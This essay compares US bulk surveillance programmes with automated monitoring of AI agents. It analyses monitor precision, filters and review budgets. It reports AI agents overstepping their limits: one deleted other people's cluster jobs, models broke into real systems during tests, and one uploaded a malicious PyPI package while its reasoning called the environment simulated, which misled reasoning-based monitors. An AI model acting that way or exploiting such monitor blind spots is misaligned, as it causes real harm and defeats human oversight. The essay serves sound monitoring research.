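# Lessons from mass intelligence collection for automated monitoring of AI agents

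## Bulk intelligence collection and the monitoring of AI agents

Bulk collection means gathering records of a whole set of communications, most of them about people under no suspicion. The United States began doing this on a large scale after the attacks of 11 September 2001, hoping to find terrorists nobody had identified. Official reviewers later asked what the effort had produced, and why agencies had failed to act on some warnings they already held.

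AI companies have since built something that looks similar. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running code or using websites, and developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI now give agents a lot of their internal work. Both companies use automated monitors to check the agents' actions for sabotage, among other things, and send a small share of cases to people. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, defines sabotage as an AI model using its access inside an organisation to exploit, manipulate or tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of a later catastrophe. An agent that altered the results of safety research would count, even if it did so by accident. Anthropic rated the risk "very low but not negligible" at the time. It raised the rating to "low" in August, after its models had gained unauthorised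 access to real computer systems during security tests that summer.

### What the United States collected after September 2001

In October 2001 President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, to begin secret surveillance without court warrants. The programme had the cover name Stellar Wind and is known in unclassified documents as the President's Surveillance Program. Under it the NSA collected the content of some international calls and emails with a suspected link to terrorism. It also collected metadata in bulk, which is data about communications, such as who contacted whom and when, without their content. When analysts found something of possible interest, they sent the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) a lead to follow up, called a tipper.

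At first, the president alone authorised the collection. Medine (2014) told the House Judiciary Committee that the NSA collected telephone records from late 2001 to early 2006 under presidential authorisations, each lasting thirty to forty-five days. In May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears the government's surveillance applications in secret, approved the collection under Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act. The court had approved the bulk collection of internet metadata in 2004 under a different provision.

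Section 215 was written for a narrower purpose, to let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation. The court's orders, which it renewed about every ninety days, covered nearly all the call records of certain telephone companies. These records included the numbers, date, time and duration of each call, but not what was said. Before an analyst could search these records, one of twenty-two designated NSA officials had to find a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that a particular number was associated with terrorism. The analyst could then use that number as a seed and retrieve every number in contact with it (one "hop"), every number in contact with those (two hops), and every number in contact with those (three hops).

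If each number had contact with fifty others and none of the contacts overlapped, a three-hop query on one seed would lead to fifty numbers at the first hop, 2,500 at the second and 125,000 at the third. In 2012 the court also approved an automated version, in which the database would run these queries periodically on every approved seed and place the results in a repository called the corporate store.

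The public learned of the programme in June 2013, when *The Guardian* published an article based on documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. Seven months later the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent agency that Medine chaired, concluded that Section 215 did not authorise it. The records had no connection to any specific investigation when the NSA collected them, and the board thought that a whole nation's phone records could not be "relevant" without redefining the word. It also objected that the companies had to supply new records every day, and that the statute allows only the FBI to obtain records. Two of the five members disagreed with part of this analysis. The board found no bad faith by officials and attributed the programme's repeated breaches of court rules to its technical complexity and scale. Congress ended bulk collection under Section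 215 with the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, does not authorise bulk collection in the sense of the telephone records programme, because collection begins with a chosen target. The NSA selects a specific foreigner or foreign entity abroad and a "selector", such as a phone number or email address, and American providers must hand over the communications, including their content. The surveillance court approves the procedures but has no say in whom the NSA targets, as Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* explains. The scale is still enormous, with nearly 350,000 targets in 2025. The NSA also acquires the messages of Americans who are in touch with those targets, and has refused to estimate how many. Bulk collection does take place overseas under Executive Order 12333, a presidential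 order whose programmes no court supervises. Just Security gives the example of the Bahamas, where the NSA recorded virtually every mobile phone call and kept the recordings for thirty days.

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection continues under a one-year certification that the court approved in March. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), Congress had not decided by mid-November whether to restore the law through the annual defence bill, and legislators still disagreed about requiring a warrant before officials search the data for information about Americans.

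Much of what outsiders know about how these programmes performed comes from official reviews. The 9/11 Commission, which reported in 2004, examined the warnings that preceded the attacks and recommended the kind of board that became the PCLOB. Congress ordered the inspectors general of five agencies, including the NSA and the Department of Justice, to review Stellar Wind, and they issued an unclassified report in 2009. After Snowden's disclosures, a review group appointed by President Obama studied the NSA's programmes, and the PCLOB reported separately on Section 215 and Section 702. The PCLOB had unusually good access. Medine listed classified briefings from the agencies, inspector general reports, court opinions and a demonstration of the telephone records system at the NSA. The PCLOB's judgement of what the programmes yielded therefore deserves more weight than the agencies' public defences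 or their critics' guesses.

### How an agent's transcript reaches a person

Agent monitoring has no comparable body of outside review, and most public information about it comes from the companies. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a study by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, outlines the general process. Separate AI models review the agents' work and flag suspicious activity, then people judge whether the flagged activity is concerning and decide what to do. GovAI knew of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that had published anything about such a system.

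Anthropic described its own monitoring in an April 2026 risk update, in enough detail to follow a single case through it. Twice, an agent running on Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model, had accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster. Suppose one of these runs has just ended.

A transcript is the stored record of an agent's run, including the instructions, the model's reasoning, its actions and their results. Each step consists of a prompt, which is the model's full input at that point, and a completion, which is what the model then produced. A monitor can only flag runs that were stored and passed to it, and Anthropic's monitors do not cover all of its agents' traffic.

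The transcript then goes to a monitor, which is an automated system, usually another AI model, that flags suspicious transcripts or actions. Anthropic used two monitors. The first read only completions, including the reasoning, and covered the most common kinds of agent work in full. The second also read the prompt, which gave it more context, and covered a sample of the traffic plus everything the first had flagged. Each flagged roughly 1% of the internal traffic it read, including the job deletions.

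A flag is a monitor's mark that a case may need attention. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for outside developers whose agents the company monitors, states that a flag does not establish that the agent acted against its instructions, and that monitoring can both miss problems and flag legitimate work.

One per cent of a large company's agent traffic is far too much for people to read, so Anthropic put a second filter behind each monitor to discard common kinds of false alarm. The filter behind the monitor that reads prompts discarded 95% of the flags. Software then summarised the remaining flags, and summarised those summaries, to bring the most worrying actions to the top. The deleted jobs did not surface. Anthropic thought this was probably because the filter was focused on the routes to disaster that the company feared most, which did not include an agent clumsily deleting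 other people's work. The company said it would have liked such cases to surface.

If the case had got through, it would have reached a researcher in AI control, the field that designs safeguards meant to hold even if a model is untrustworthy. These researchers read about fifty runs a week. That figure seems not to have changed since. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's later and longer account, also gives about fifty a week.

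If the researcher finds the behaviour strange enough, the response begins with a report posted on the company's internal messaging system. Staff then decide how much effort to put into it. They may reverse what the agent did, search for similar actions elsewhere, add a security patch or a new monitor, and change how the company trains later models. Anthropic said it had not evaluated how well these investigations catch a misaligned model. It expected them to deal with blatant misbehaviour but was less sure about subtle cases without clear evidence.

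OpenAI's system is broadly similar but has more automated steps. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists four layers before the human response. The lowest layer consists of activation probes, small detectors that work on a model's internal numerical state instead of its text. The next three are a model that reviews the work, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. IT Brief Australia reported that OpenAI used an earlier version to monitor tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months, and that about 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity. Many of those came from staff deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behavior such as coherent scheming.

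### Offline and blocking monitors

In the Anthropic example, the jobs were gone before any monitor checked the transcript. Offline monitoring reviews an agent's actions after they have been carried out. A blocking monitor checks each action beforehand and can stop it. Anthropic built one for its internal security tests in August 2026, after that summer's unauthorised access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), this monitor looks for attempts to break out of a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

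Some systems fall in between. The monitoring that OpenAI offers developers runs alongside the agent and can halt a conversation partway. An action may already be complete by then, and OpenAI warns that halting does not undo it.

A company may choose to review an agent's actions afterwards partly for practical reasons. Checking every action beforehand slows the agent down, and a false alarm from a blocking monitor interrupts somebody's work, while one from an offline monitor takes only some time to read. Anthropic also argued that many bad actions can be reversed, and that the damage from others is small compared with the value of catching a model in the act, because one caught case helps the company prevent later ones. This argument is reasonable, but it covers only harm from which the company can recover, and no later review can undo a leaked secret or an attack on an outside system.

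### The terms for measuring detection

How well monitoring works depends partly on the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are truly harmful. For serious misbehaviour by agents, it appears to be tiny. After its models' break-ins, Anthropic searched about 481 million stored transcripts for signs that a model had reached the internet. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents that the company already knew about.

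Recall is the share of truly harmful cases that are flagged, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly harmful. Improving one tends to worsen the other. A monitor that flagged every transcript would have perfect recall but almost no precision, while one that flagged only the most blatant case of the year might have perfect precision but almost no recall. Reviewers can estimate precision from the cases they read. Recall is much harder to estimate because it depends on harmful cases that nobody noticed. Companies estimate it by testing whether monitoring catches synthetic attacks, which are constructed transcripts containing harmful actions.

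Recall also depends on where in the system it is measured. Anthropic's monitor caught the deleted jobs, but the system as a whole missed them. GovAI likewise complains that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how often those attacks get past the later filters to a human reader.

The review budget is the number of flagged cases that people can examine in a given period, about fifty runs a week at Anthropic. Triage means deciding which flagged cases to examine, who examines them, in what order and how closely. When the budget is small, triage determines much of what the organisation learns. Alert fatigue occurs when people who receive many alerts, most of them false, become less attentive and responsive.

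### The comparison

The NSA after 2001 and an AI company in 2026 both search a very large record for rare harm and have few people to read the results. The intelligence agencies did this for many years, and official reviewers with access to the files recorded where it went wrong. How much of that experience applies to monitoring AI agents?

The NSA was looking for strangers outside its control, while an AI company owns the agent and can stop it, retrain it or take away its access. Under Section 215, analysts had phone numbers and call times but not what was said. A company's monitors can usually read the agent's reasoning as well as its actions, though the reasoning may not be a complete or honest account of why the agent acted. The company can also rerun the agent from the same starting point to see whether it does the same thing, which no investigator can do with a human suspect. An NSA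 analyst needed a suspicious number before looking at anyone's calls, whereas an agent monitor starts with no suspect and reads whatever the company sends it.

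## What bulk collection produced, according to the official reviews

Official reviewers have published figures on the results of two American bulk collection programmes, Stellar Wind and the Section 215 telephone records programme that grew out of it. Very few leads from either programme made a difference to an investigation. The reviewers disagreed about how much this weakened the case for the programmes, partly because they disagreed about what to count.

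### What the FBI made of the NSA's leads

In January 2006, a month after it revealed part of Stellar Wind, *The New York Times* reported that tips from the NSA had swamped the FBI. Hundreds of agents had to check thousands of tips a month, according to Dawn's summary of the story, *FBI, NSA were at odds after 9/11* (2006). An unnamed former FBI official described chasing a number, finding that it belonged to a schoolteacher and closing the case. After a thousand numbers like that, "you get some frustration", the official said in a passage reprinted in Salon's *Dead ends or innocent Americans* (2006). Other officials complained that the tips took agents away from more productive work. Reporters tend to hear from people with a grievance, so these accounts would be weak evidence on their own.

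The Justice Department inspector general's *Review of the Department of Justice's Involvement with the President's Surveillance Program* (2009) is better supported, because the inspector general's staff could read the FBI's files and question the agents who had handled the leads. The government later released the review with the total number of leads blacked out.

An FBI team stationed at the NSA turned the tippers into leads for the bureau's field offices. It usually marked telephone numbers that were new to the FBI as "Action" leads, which an office had to pursue. From October 2003, the office did so through a "threat assessment". Agents searched government and commercial databases for the number's user, often interviewed that person, and usually closed the lead after finding no link to terrorism. None of the agents interviewed by the inspector general's staff could recall opening an investigation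 as a result, though the files showed that offices occasionally did.

Some of the false leads came from shared telephones. In Seattle, several people who had received suspicious calls had relatives abroad who had no telephone at home and called from local shops that sold prepaid calls. The NSA may have been right that a suspected terrorist used the same telephone, but the shop's other customers used it too.

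The FBI's main attempt to measure how useful the leads were took one week in January 2006. About thirty analysts took a random sample of the telephone numbers and e-mail addresses ("tippers") that the NSA had sent the bureau from late 2001 to the end of 2005, and traced each one through the bureau's records. They called a tipper "significant" if it had led to the identification of a terrorist, the deportation of a suspected terrorist, or an informant who could report on terrorists. A second analyst, who knew the programme, checked each positive finding, and a unit chief made the final decision. In the sample, 1.2 per cent of the tippers were significant.

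Under this strict test, a lead that caused the FBI to open a full investigation counted only if one of those three results followed. The analysts had started with a looser definition but abandoned it because they did not think they could get statistically sound results from it in a week.

Half the tippers in the sample had no known outcome. FBI headquarters had judged 28 per cent unimportant and never passed them on, and field offices had reported no result for another 22 per cent. The analysts counted all of these as not significant. The FBI rejected a suggestion to ask the field offices directly, fearing that the questions would expose the secret programme. Excluding that half of the sample raises the share of significant tippers to about 2.4 per cent, which is still low. The method also largely missed "Discretionary" leads, which offices did not have to report on, although FBI staff said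 that some of these had helped existing investigations.

In the same month the FBI reviewed every e-mail address that the NSA had supplied from August 2004 to January 2006 and found none significant, but many of the related investigations were still open and some of the addresses had only recently reached the field offices. The dates used here come from the inspector general, who traced the e-mail leads to metadata. A 2015 account in the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette instead dated the sampled leads to 2001–04 and attributed the e-mail leads to wiretapping.

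The inspector general concluded that Stellar Wind "played a limited role" in the FBI's counterterrorism work but had value in some cases. His staff examined five investigations that officials often cited as successes, and in some of them a tip had prompted useful work. The NSA had recommended another as an example of the programme's contribution, but the FBI's counterterrorism division searched its databases, asked the agents on the case and found that the tips had played no part. The FBI's leaders viewed the same statistics more favourably and decided, partly because of the 1.2 per cent, that the programme was "of value".

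Much less is known about the other agencies that received the reports. The Inspectors General of the DoJ, DoD, CIA, NSA and ODNI (2009) conducted about 200 interviews and found that only the FBI had a systematic way of tracking what became of the information. The CIA had none, so its inspector general could not judge how useful the programme had been there. Analysts at the National Counterterrorism Center, which brings together intelligence from several agencies, called the reports useful but could not recall a specific one that had given them something to act on.

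Secrecy may also have lowered the yield. Too few working-level CIA officers had access to the programme, and those who did often found its reports vague and turned to other sources. FBI agents complained that the leads contained almost nothing about the foreign suspect or the nature of the contact. This lack of detail may be why some of the leads came to nothing.

### From fifty-four successes to one case

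After Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013, the intelligence agencies listed fifty-four events in which they said surveillance under Section 215 or Section 702 had contributed to a success. The list soon circulated as a count of disrupted plots. At a Senate hearing that October, Senator Patrick Leahy called the claim "plainly wrong", because not all of the events were plots and not all had been thwarted. According to Somaliland Current's *The Whole Haystack*, Leahy also noted that the NSA's deputy director had said there was really only one case in which terrorist activity would have continued without the bulk telephone records. Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, agreed.

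Only twelve of the fifty-four events involved Section 215. emptywheel's *Did DOJ Prosecute Basaaly Moalin Just to Have a Section 215 “Success”?*, a blog post on the hearing, describes how Alexander's own figures reduced those twelve to the one unique case.

For each of the twelve cases, the PCLOB asked what the telephone records had contributed and whether investigators could have achieved the same result by requesting particular people's records. It sorted the cases by the kind of benefit they showed, and one case could fall into several categories. Medine told Congress that the board had sent parts of the draft analysis to the intelligence agencies to check for factual errors, but that nobody outside the board had reviewed the substance of its analysis or its recommendations.

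| Benefit from the telephone records | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| Showing that a suspect or plot abroad had no apparent US contacts | 5 |
| Adding or confirming details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Helping investigators to rank leads in an urgent case | 4 |
| Identifying an unknown suspect | 1 |
| Finding that a known suspect had entered the United States | 0 |
| Discovering a plot | 0 |
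| Disrupting a plot | 0 |

Officials had often pointed to the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway. The NSA was monitoring an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan when somebody in the United States e-mailed the courier for advice on mixing explosives. The FBI identified the sender as Najibullah Zazi, who lived near Denver, and followed him to New York. Zazi discovered he was under surveillance and abandoned the plan. The NSA also searched its telephone records, but the only concrete result was an unknown number belonging to one of Zazi's accomplices, Adis Medunjanin, whom the FBI already knew about. The bureau did not arrest Medunjanin until January 2010, months after the plot had collapsed, so the speed of the search made no practical difference either.

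In two of the other well-known cases, the telephone records only duplicated information the FBI had obtained by other means. One case involved an early plan to attack the New York Stock Exchange, and the other involved David Headley's part in a plot against a Danish newspaper.

The one previously unknown suspect was Basaaly Moalin, a taxi driver in San Diego. In 2007 the NSA told the FBI that his phone number was indirectly connected to one in Somalia that the NSA associated with al-Shabaab, an al-Qaeda affiliate. The FBI had investigated Moalin some years earlier and closed the case for lack of information, but it reopened the case after the NSA's tip. In 2013 a court convicted him and three others of funding al-Shabaab, though none of them was charged with planning an attack.

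The PCLOB thought the FBI might well have found Moalin anyway, because his number was already linked to open investigations. It also doubted that bulk collection was necessary, since the NSA started with a particular Somali number and could have requested the records of calls to and from it. According to Common Dreams (2014), the FBI waited two months after the tip before investigating Moalin and tapping his phone, which weakens the argument that bulk records were valuable because they were fast.

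In January 2014 the PCLOB reported that it knew of no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made "a concrete difference in the outcome". The President's Review Group, which President Obama had appointed, had written in December 2013 that the information from the telephone records was "not essential to preventing attacks" and that officials could readily have obtained it in time with conventional orders. New America, a Washington think tank, examined the cases of 225 people and found that the surveillance of American phone metadata had had "no discernible impact" on preventing acts of terrorism.

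In 2015 Congress replaced the programme with a narrower one, under which telephone companies kept the records and the NSA requested those within two hops of an approved number. The PCLOB reported in 2020 that this successor had cost about $100 million over four years and produced fifteen intelligence reports, only two of which gave the FBI information it did not already have. The FBI looked into one and took no further action, while the other led it to open a foreign intelligence investigation. The NSA had already shut the programme down in 2019, after technical problems caused it to receive records it had no authority to collect.

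### The case for collecting in bulk

Two of the PCLOB's five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, opposed ending the Section 215 programme. Brand argued against judging a preventive tool by whether it had already stopped an attack. She thought the programme's main benefit was that investigators could get the records immediately if they needed them, which might not happen until the next large plot. Cook agreed that the government had not shown that the programme, as designed, justified its risks to privacy. But she thought her colleagues had paid too much attention to attacks prevented. She also valued a tool that helped investigators narrow down suspects, check intelligence from other sources and gain some "peace of mind".

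The majority had considered the comparison with a burglar alarm or fire insurance, which can be worth paying for even before anything happens. It answered that there had already been plots, and the programme had provided no advance notice of the subway plot or of the attempts to bomb an airliner on Christmas Day 2009 and Times Square in 2010. This seems a good answer to the claim that the records would expose the next plot, but it is weaker against Brand's more modest claim that they would help investigators once they had a suspect.

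The dissenters and their allies also cited the attacks of September 2001. Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA who had served on the President's Review Group, wrote that the programme would probably have prevented them. The board's majority replied that the NSA already knew the Yemeni number that one of the hijackers was calling from San Diego, and that the government could have asked telephone companies for the records of that number alone.

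Even so, the board accepted that bulk records could reveal connections that individual requests would miss. Suppose a suspect often calls someone who seems ordinary, and that person also calls a second suspect. An investigator with limited time might never request the ordinary person's records, but a single search of a database containing everybody's records would show the link. In seven years of the programme, however, the board saw little evidence that this ability had produced a result that investigators could not have obtained without it.

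The PCLOB took a much more favourable view of Section 702 in a separate report in July 2014. The board counted about thirty cases in which the communications of chosen targets first revealed unknown terrorists or plots, compared with the telephone programme's single suspect. This suggests that starting from well-chosen targets may be more useful than collecting a complete set of records. However, Section 702 also gave analysts the content of messages, which could explain some of the difference.

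The strongest official support for bulk powers comes from Britain. In 2016 David Anderson, then the independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, examined the powers the government wanted Parliament to confirm in a new law. The intelligence agencies gave his team internal documents and about sixty case studies. Anderson found a proven operational case for intercepting communications in bulk, acquiring telephone and internet records in bulk, and holding large sets of personal data. He saw a distinct but not yet proven case for hacking devices in bulk. He also found that where other methods existed, they were often slower, more dangerous or more intrusive.

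Anderson knew of the American findings but noted that the two countries used their records very differently. The NSA had searched its telephone database for only about 300 seed numbers in a year, whereas MI5, Britain's domestic security service, made 20,042 applications to use its equivalent records in 2015. A tool used that often probably helps investigators, but frequent use does not prove that it does, and the agencies themselves had supplied the case studies. Anderson's findings and the PCLOB's are also less contradictory than they look, because the government had not asked him whether the powers were proportionate. The PCLOB weighed the telephone programme's results against its harm to privacy, while Anderson mainly asked whether the powers worked and whether anything else would have worked as well.

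President Obama wanted to know whether software could let the intelligence agencies collect only targeted information and still do what they did with bulk data. A committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, considered the question in 2015 and found no software that could fully replace bulk collection. When a new suspect appears, investigators want to know whom that person contacted in earlier months, before anyone had a reason to watch. Targeted collection can begin only once there is a target, so those earlier records will exist only if someone happened to keep them. The committee did not decide whether the ability to search past records justified the drawbacks of bulk collection.

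Stored records of AI agents' activity can be useful even if routine monitoring of them finds very little, which is roughly what Brand said about the telephone database. After its models broke into outside systems, Anthropic could search hundreds of millions of earlier transcripts for similar behaviour because it had kept even those that no monitor had flagged.

### What the counts leave out

A count of plots stopped leaves out the value of reassurance. In five of the twelve Section 215 cases, the telephone records suggested that a foreign plot had no connection to the United States, so investigators could turn their attention elsewhere. Michael Hayden, who ran the NSA when Stellar Wind began, told the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General that the enemy may not have been as embedded in the country as officials had feared, and that the programme had helped to establish this.

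The more likely a search was to detect a problem, the more reassuring it is when it finds nothing. The Section 215 orders covered only certain telephone companies, and a careful plotter could have avoided the telephone. The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's search of its old transcripts, which found only the incidents the company already knew about. That result is reassuring to the extent that the first automated scan would have flagged a less obvious case.

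The PCLOB also looked for benefits from speed, which a simple count of plots leaves out. In four urgent investigations, the NSA quickly passed numbers from the telephone records to the FBI, but this did not help disrupt an attack in any of them. The board gave some weight to the reassurance of records showing that there was no threat, but it questioned whether this could justify collecting every American's call records.

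The FBI also argued, in a document prepared for a 2007 briefing by its deputy director, John Pistole, that success should include plots that never formed because an investigation had disrupted them. This has surely happened at some point, but nobody can count such plots, and one could make the same argument for a programme that had achieved nothing.

Counting useful leads has the opposite fault, because it ignores the time spent on useless ones. Of the tippers the NSA sent the FBI, 1.2 per cent were significant, or about one in eighty-three, and headquarters passed roughly sixty of every eighty-three on to field offices. Terrorists are so rare that even a good method of finding them would produce mostly false leads, so the ratio alone does not show that the programme was bad. The FBI's study did not record how long each lead took to check or what the agents would otherwise have been doing,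 and both are needed to judge whether the ratio was acceptable.

One supervisor complained to the inspector general that headquarters had made the field offices into "insurance carriers", responsible for investigating every lead but without the details they needed to rank them. Robert Mueller, the FBI's director, said his philosophy after September 2001 was that "no lead goes unaddressed". The inspector general recommended that the bureau regularly consider whether to spend its limited resources investigating every lead. The FBI also often kept information about the jobs, foreign travel and families of people it had cleared of any connection to terrorism.

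Mueller also told the inspector general that he would not dismiss a programme because of a low "percentage of hits". He said it was very difficult to measure an intelligence programme's effectiveness without "tagging" its leads. A tag is a label that stays with a lead from its arrival until the investigation ends. With tags, a reviewer could find every case in which a lead had played a part, even if it had only confirmed a suspicion or helped to justify a wiretap.

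The FBI had not set this up. Its general counsel, Valerie Caproni, tried to assess Stellar Wind in early 2004 but found it difficult to do so meaningfully, because field offices did not yet have to report what had come of the leads. Headquarters made reporting mandatory that October, three years after the programme began. Mueller made his point in defence of the programme, but without tags, officials also had little basis for saying that it worked.

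Tagging leads would still not show whether they mattered. In the subway case, a reviewer following tagged leads would have found that the NSA supplied a conspirator's number, and might have recorded a success. The PCLOB reached a different conclusion because it also asked what the FBI already knew. A useful record would therefore include what investigators knew when the lead arrived, how much time they spent on it, and how the case ended.

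Keeping such a record should be much easier for an AI company. The monitor, the reviewers and the people who respond are all in one organisation, and the company has less need to hide the source of a flag from them. The company could also record whether somebody had already noticed the problem another way, such as an engineer finding that a job had disappeared. It would then know which monitors were detecting problems that nobody else had noticed.

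### What a low yield shows about detection

The share of leads that prove useful is a measure of precision, and nobody can calculate recall from it.

Several things could explain the FBI's figure of 1.2 per cent. There may have been few terrorists in the country to find, as Hayden came to believe. The NSA's method was also indirect, and most of the leads concerned numbers and addresses at best one or two steps removed from a suspected terrorist's. In other cases the FBI already had the information. Some leads contained so little detail that an agent could have found the right person without realising it. Telling agents more would have made sense if the leads were too bare, but there was nothing to fix if terrorists were simply rare.

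The reviewers learned about missed cases mostly from plots that surfaced in some other way. The PCLOB cited three attempted attacks that the telephone programme had not warned of. This is fair evidence that the programme's recall was poor for plots of this kind, but three cases are very few, and the list excludes any plot that nobody discovered.

An AI company that looks only at what its monitors flag faces the same problem. OpenAI's monitors found no real case at the highest severity level in five months of internal coding work. Either no such case occurred or the monitors missed it, and OpenAI can't tell which from the number of alerts. OpenAI is better able to find out than the NSA was, because it can test its monitors with synthetic attacks.

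## Why a good detector still produces mostly false alarms

About one in eighty-three leads that the NSA sent the FBI proved significant. Even an excellent detector can have a much lower hit rate if its target is rare enough, and serious sabotage by AI agents seems to be very rare.

### Calculating precision

Suppose a company's agents produce 1,000,000 transcripts a week, of which ten are harmful. Its monitor has a recall of 90 per cent, so it flags nine of the ten. It also has a false positive rate of 1 per cent, so it flags about 10,000 of the 999,990 harmless transcripts. Only about one in 1,100 flagged transcripts is therefore harmful.

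Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, gives the precision of any detector from the same three quantities. If b is the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then:

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

The numerator is the share of all transcripts that are both harmful and flagged, and the denominator is the share that are flagged. In the example, b is 0.00001, r is 0.9 and f is 0.01, so the precision is 0.000009 divided by 0.0100089, or about 0.0009.

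In this case 99.9 per cent of the flags are false, though people can easily misread "1 per cent false positives" as meaning that only 1 per cent are. Statisticians call the mistake of ignoring how rare the target is the base-rate fallacy.

If reviewers pick fifty of these flags at random each week, they will find a harmful transcript about once every 22 weeks. In a year they will read 2,600 flags, and there is about a one in ten chance that they will find no harmful transcripts, even though the agents will have produced 520. If one transcript a week were harmful instead of ten, the reviewers would find one about every four years.

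The monitor in this example is quite good. A transcript that it flags is ninety times as likely to be harmful as one picked at random, but harmful transcripts are so rare that a flagged one is still unlikely to be harmful. Overall accuracy is a misleading measure here. The monitor classifies about 99 per cent of transcripts correctly, while a useless monitor that never flagged anything would classify 99.999 per cent correctly.

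Better recall would hardly help the reviewers. Perfect recall would raise the number of true flags from nine to ten, and the reviewers would find a harmful transcript every 20 weeks instead of every 22. Cutting the false positive rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would reduce the false flags to about 1,000, and the reviewers would find a harmful transcript roughly every two weeks.

Engineers can usually lower the false positive rate by raising the threshold, the suspicion score above which the monitor flags a transcript. This also lowers recall. Suppose a tenfold cut in false positives halved the monitor's recall to 45 per cent. Reviewers would find harmful cases in about five times as many of the transcripts they read, even though the monitor missed more than half of all harmful cases. A company that judged its monitoring by the number of cases its reviewers found would see this as a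 clear improvement, but whether it was one would depend on what happened to the cases the monitor no longer flagged.

### Adding a second filter

A company can also put a second filter between the monitor and the reviewers, as Anthropic does. Suppose this filter rechecks every flagged transcript and keeps 90 per cent of true flags but only 0.5 per cent of false ones. On average, 8.1 of the nine true flags survive, along with about fifty of the 10,000 false ones. That leaves about 58 flags, and reviewers who read fifty of them will find about seven harmful cases a week.

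The company has gone from finding one case every 22 weeks to finding seven a week without hiring anybody. But the filter discards nearly one harmful case a week that the monitor had flagged.

The filter also needs fairly little compute, because it reads only about 1 per cent of the transcripts, so the company can use a slower and more capable model for it. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) describes a similar approach in Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which check a model's output for violations of the company's policies. The classifiers had added 23 per cent to the compute needed to run the model. Anthropic cut this overhead to about 1 per cent by running a lightweight check on all traffic and a more intensive analysis only on the small share that looked risky.

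### When both filters make the same mistakes

The figure of seven a week depends on the filter rejecting 99.5 per cent of the monitor's false flags. An engineer might get that number by testing the filter on ordinary harmless transcripts. In use, however, the harmless transcripts it receives will be ones the monitor wrongly flagged, such as one in which an agent deletes many files because somebody asked it to. Whatever caused the monitor's error may well cause the filter to make the same one, especially if both run on the same model or read the same text.

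If 20 per cent of the false flags get through the filter instead of 0.5 per cent, reviewers face about 2,000 false flags and eight true ones, and they find a harmful case about once every five weeks. The filter still helps, but nearly all of the gain is lost.

The engineer's test may have been accurate. A filter can flag 0.5 per cent of harmless transcripts overall while flagging 20 per cent of those the monitor wrongly flagged and 0.3 per cent of the rest. To learn how useful the filter will be, the company has to test it on transcripts that the monitor has flagged.

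The filter behind Anthropic's prompt-reading monitor discarded 95 per cent of flags. If the filter in the example discarded the same share of false flags and kept 90 per cent of the true ones, reviewers would find a harmful case about every nine days. However, Anthropic's filter also discarded the deleted jobs, so it is unclear how many true flags it keeps.

Monitors can also miss the same harmful cases. This matters little when both the monitor and the filter must flag a case, because anything the monitor misses is already lost. It matters much more when a company runs two monitors side by side, hoping that one will catch what the other misses. If each misses 10 per cent of harmful cases, together they miss only 1 per cent when their errors are unrelated, but still 10 per cent when they miss the same cases.

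One of the break-ins that Anthropic investigated in 2026 shows how this could happen. During a security exercise, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic later tested new offline monitors on the incidents. They caught the others but would have missed this one, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated and the actions as harming nobody.

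Adding more monitors that relied on the model's reasoning might have made no difference. The company's blocking monitors, which look for escape attempts and unexpected internet access, reliably caught this kind of behaviour in Anthropic's tests. Two monitors that look for different things are less likely to make the same mistake, so a company may gain more from a mediocre monitor of a new kind than from a slightly better copy of the one it has.

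### Earlier arguments about intruders and terrorists

Computer security researchers faced the base-rate problem long before AI agents existed. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson considered a small office network that logged 1,000,000 records of activity a day. He grouped the records into 100,000 events of ten records each and assumed that two of those events were intrusions.

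With a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, the system would raise one false alarm a day, so even if it caught both intrusions, a third of its alarms would be false. With a rate of 1 in 1,000, it would raise a hundred false alarms a day, and at most 2 per cent of its alarms would be true. Axelsson concluded that such a system was limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise intrusions. He expected a security officer to start ignoring the system if even half of its alarms were false.

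Axelsson then compared this requirement with published tests of real detectors. Several had false alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high. The best results came close to meeting the requirement, and some were from detectors that looked for traces of known attacks. In one large test, though, the detection rates of such detectors fell sharply on attacks that were new to them. Detectors that looked for unusual behaviour could in principle catch new attacks, but they raised far more false alarms.

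Low precision doesn't justify ignoring an alarm, either. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, a later paper on the same problem, points out that responding to every signal is expensive when few users are hackers, but ignoring the signals makes the system useless.

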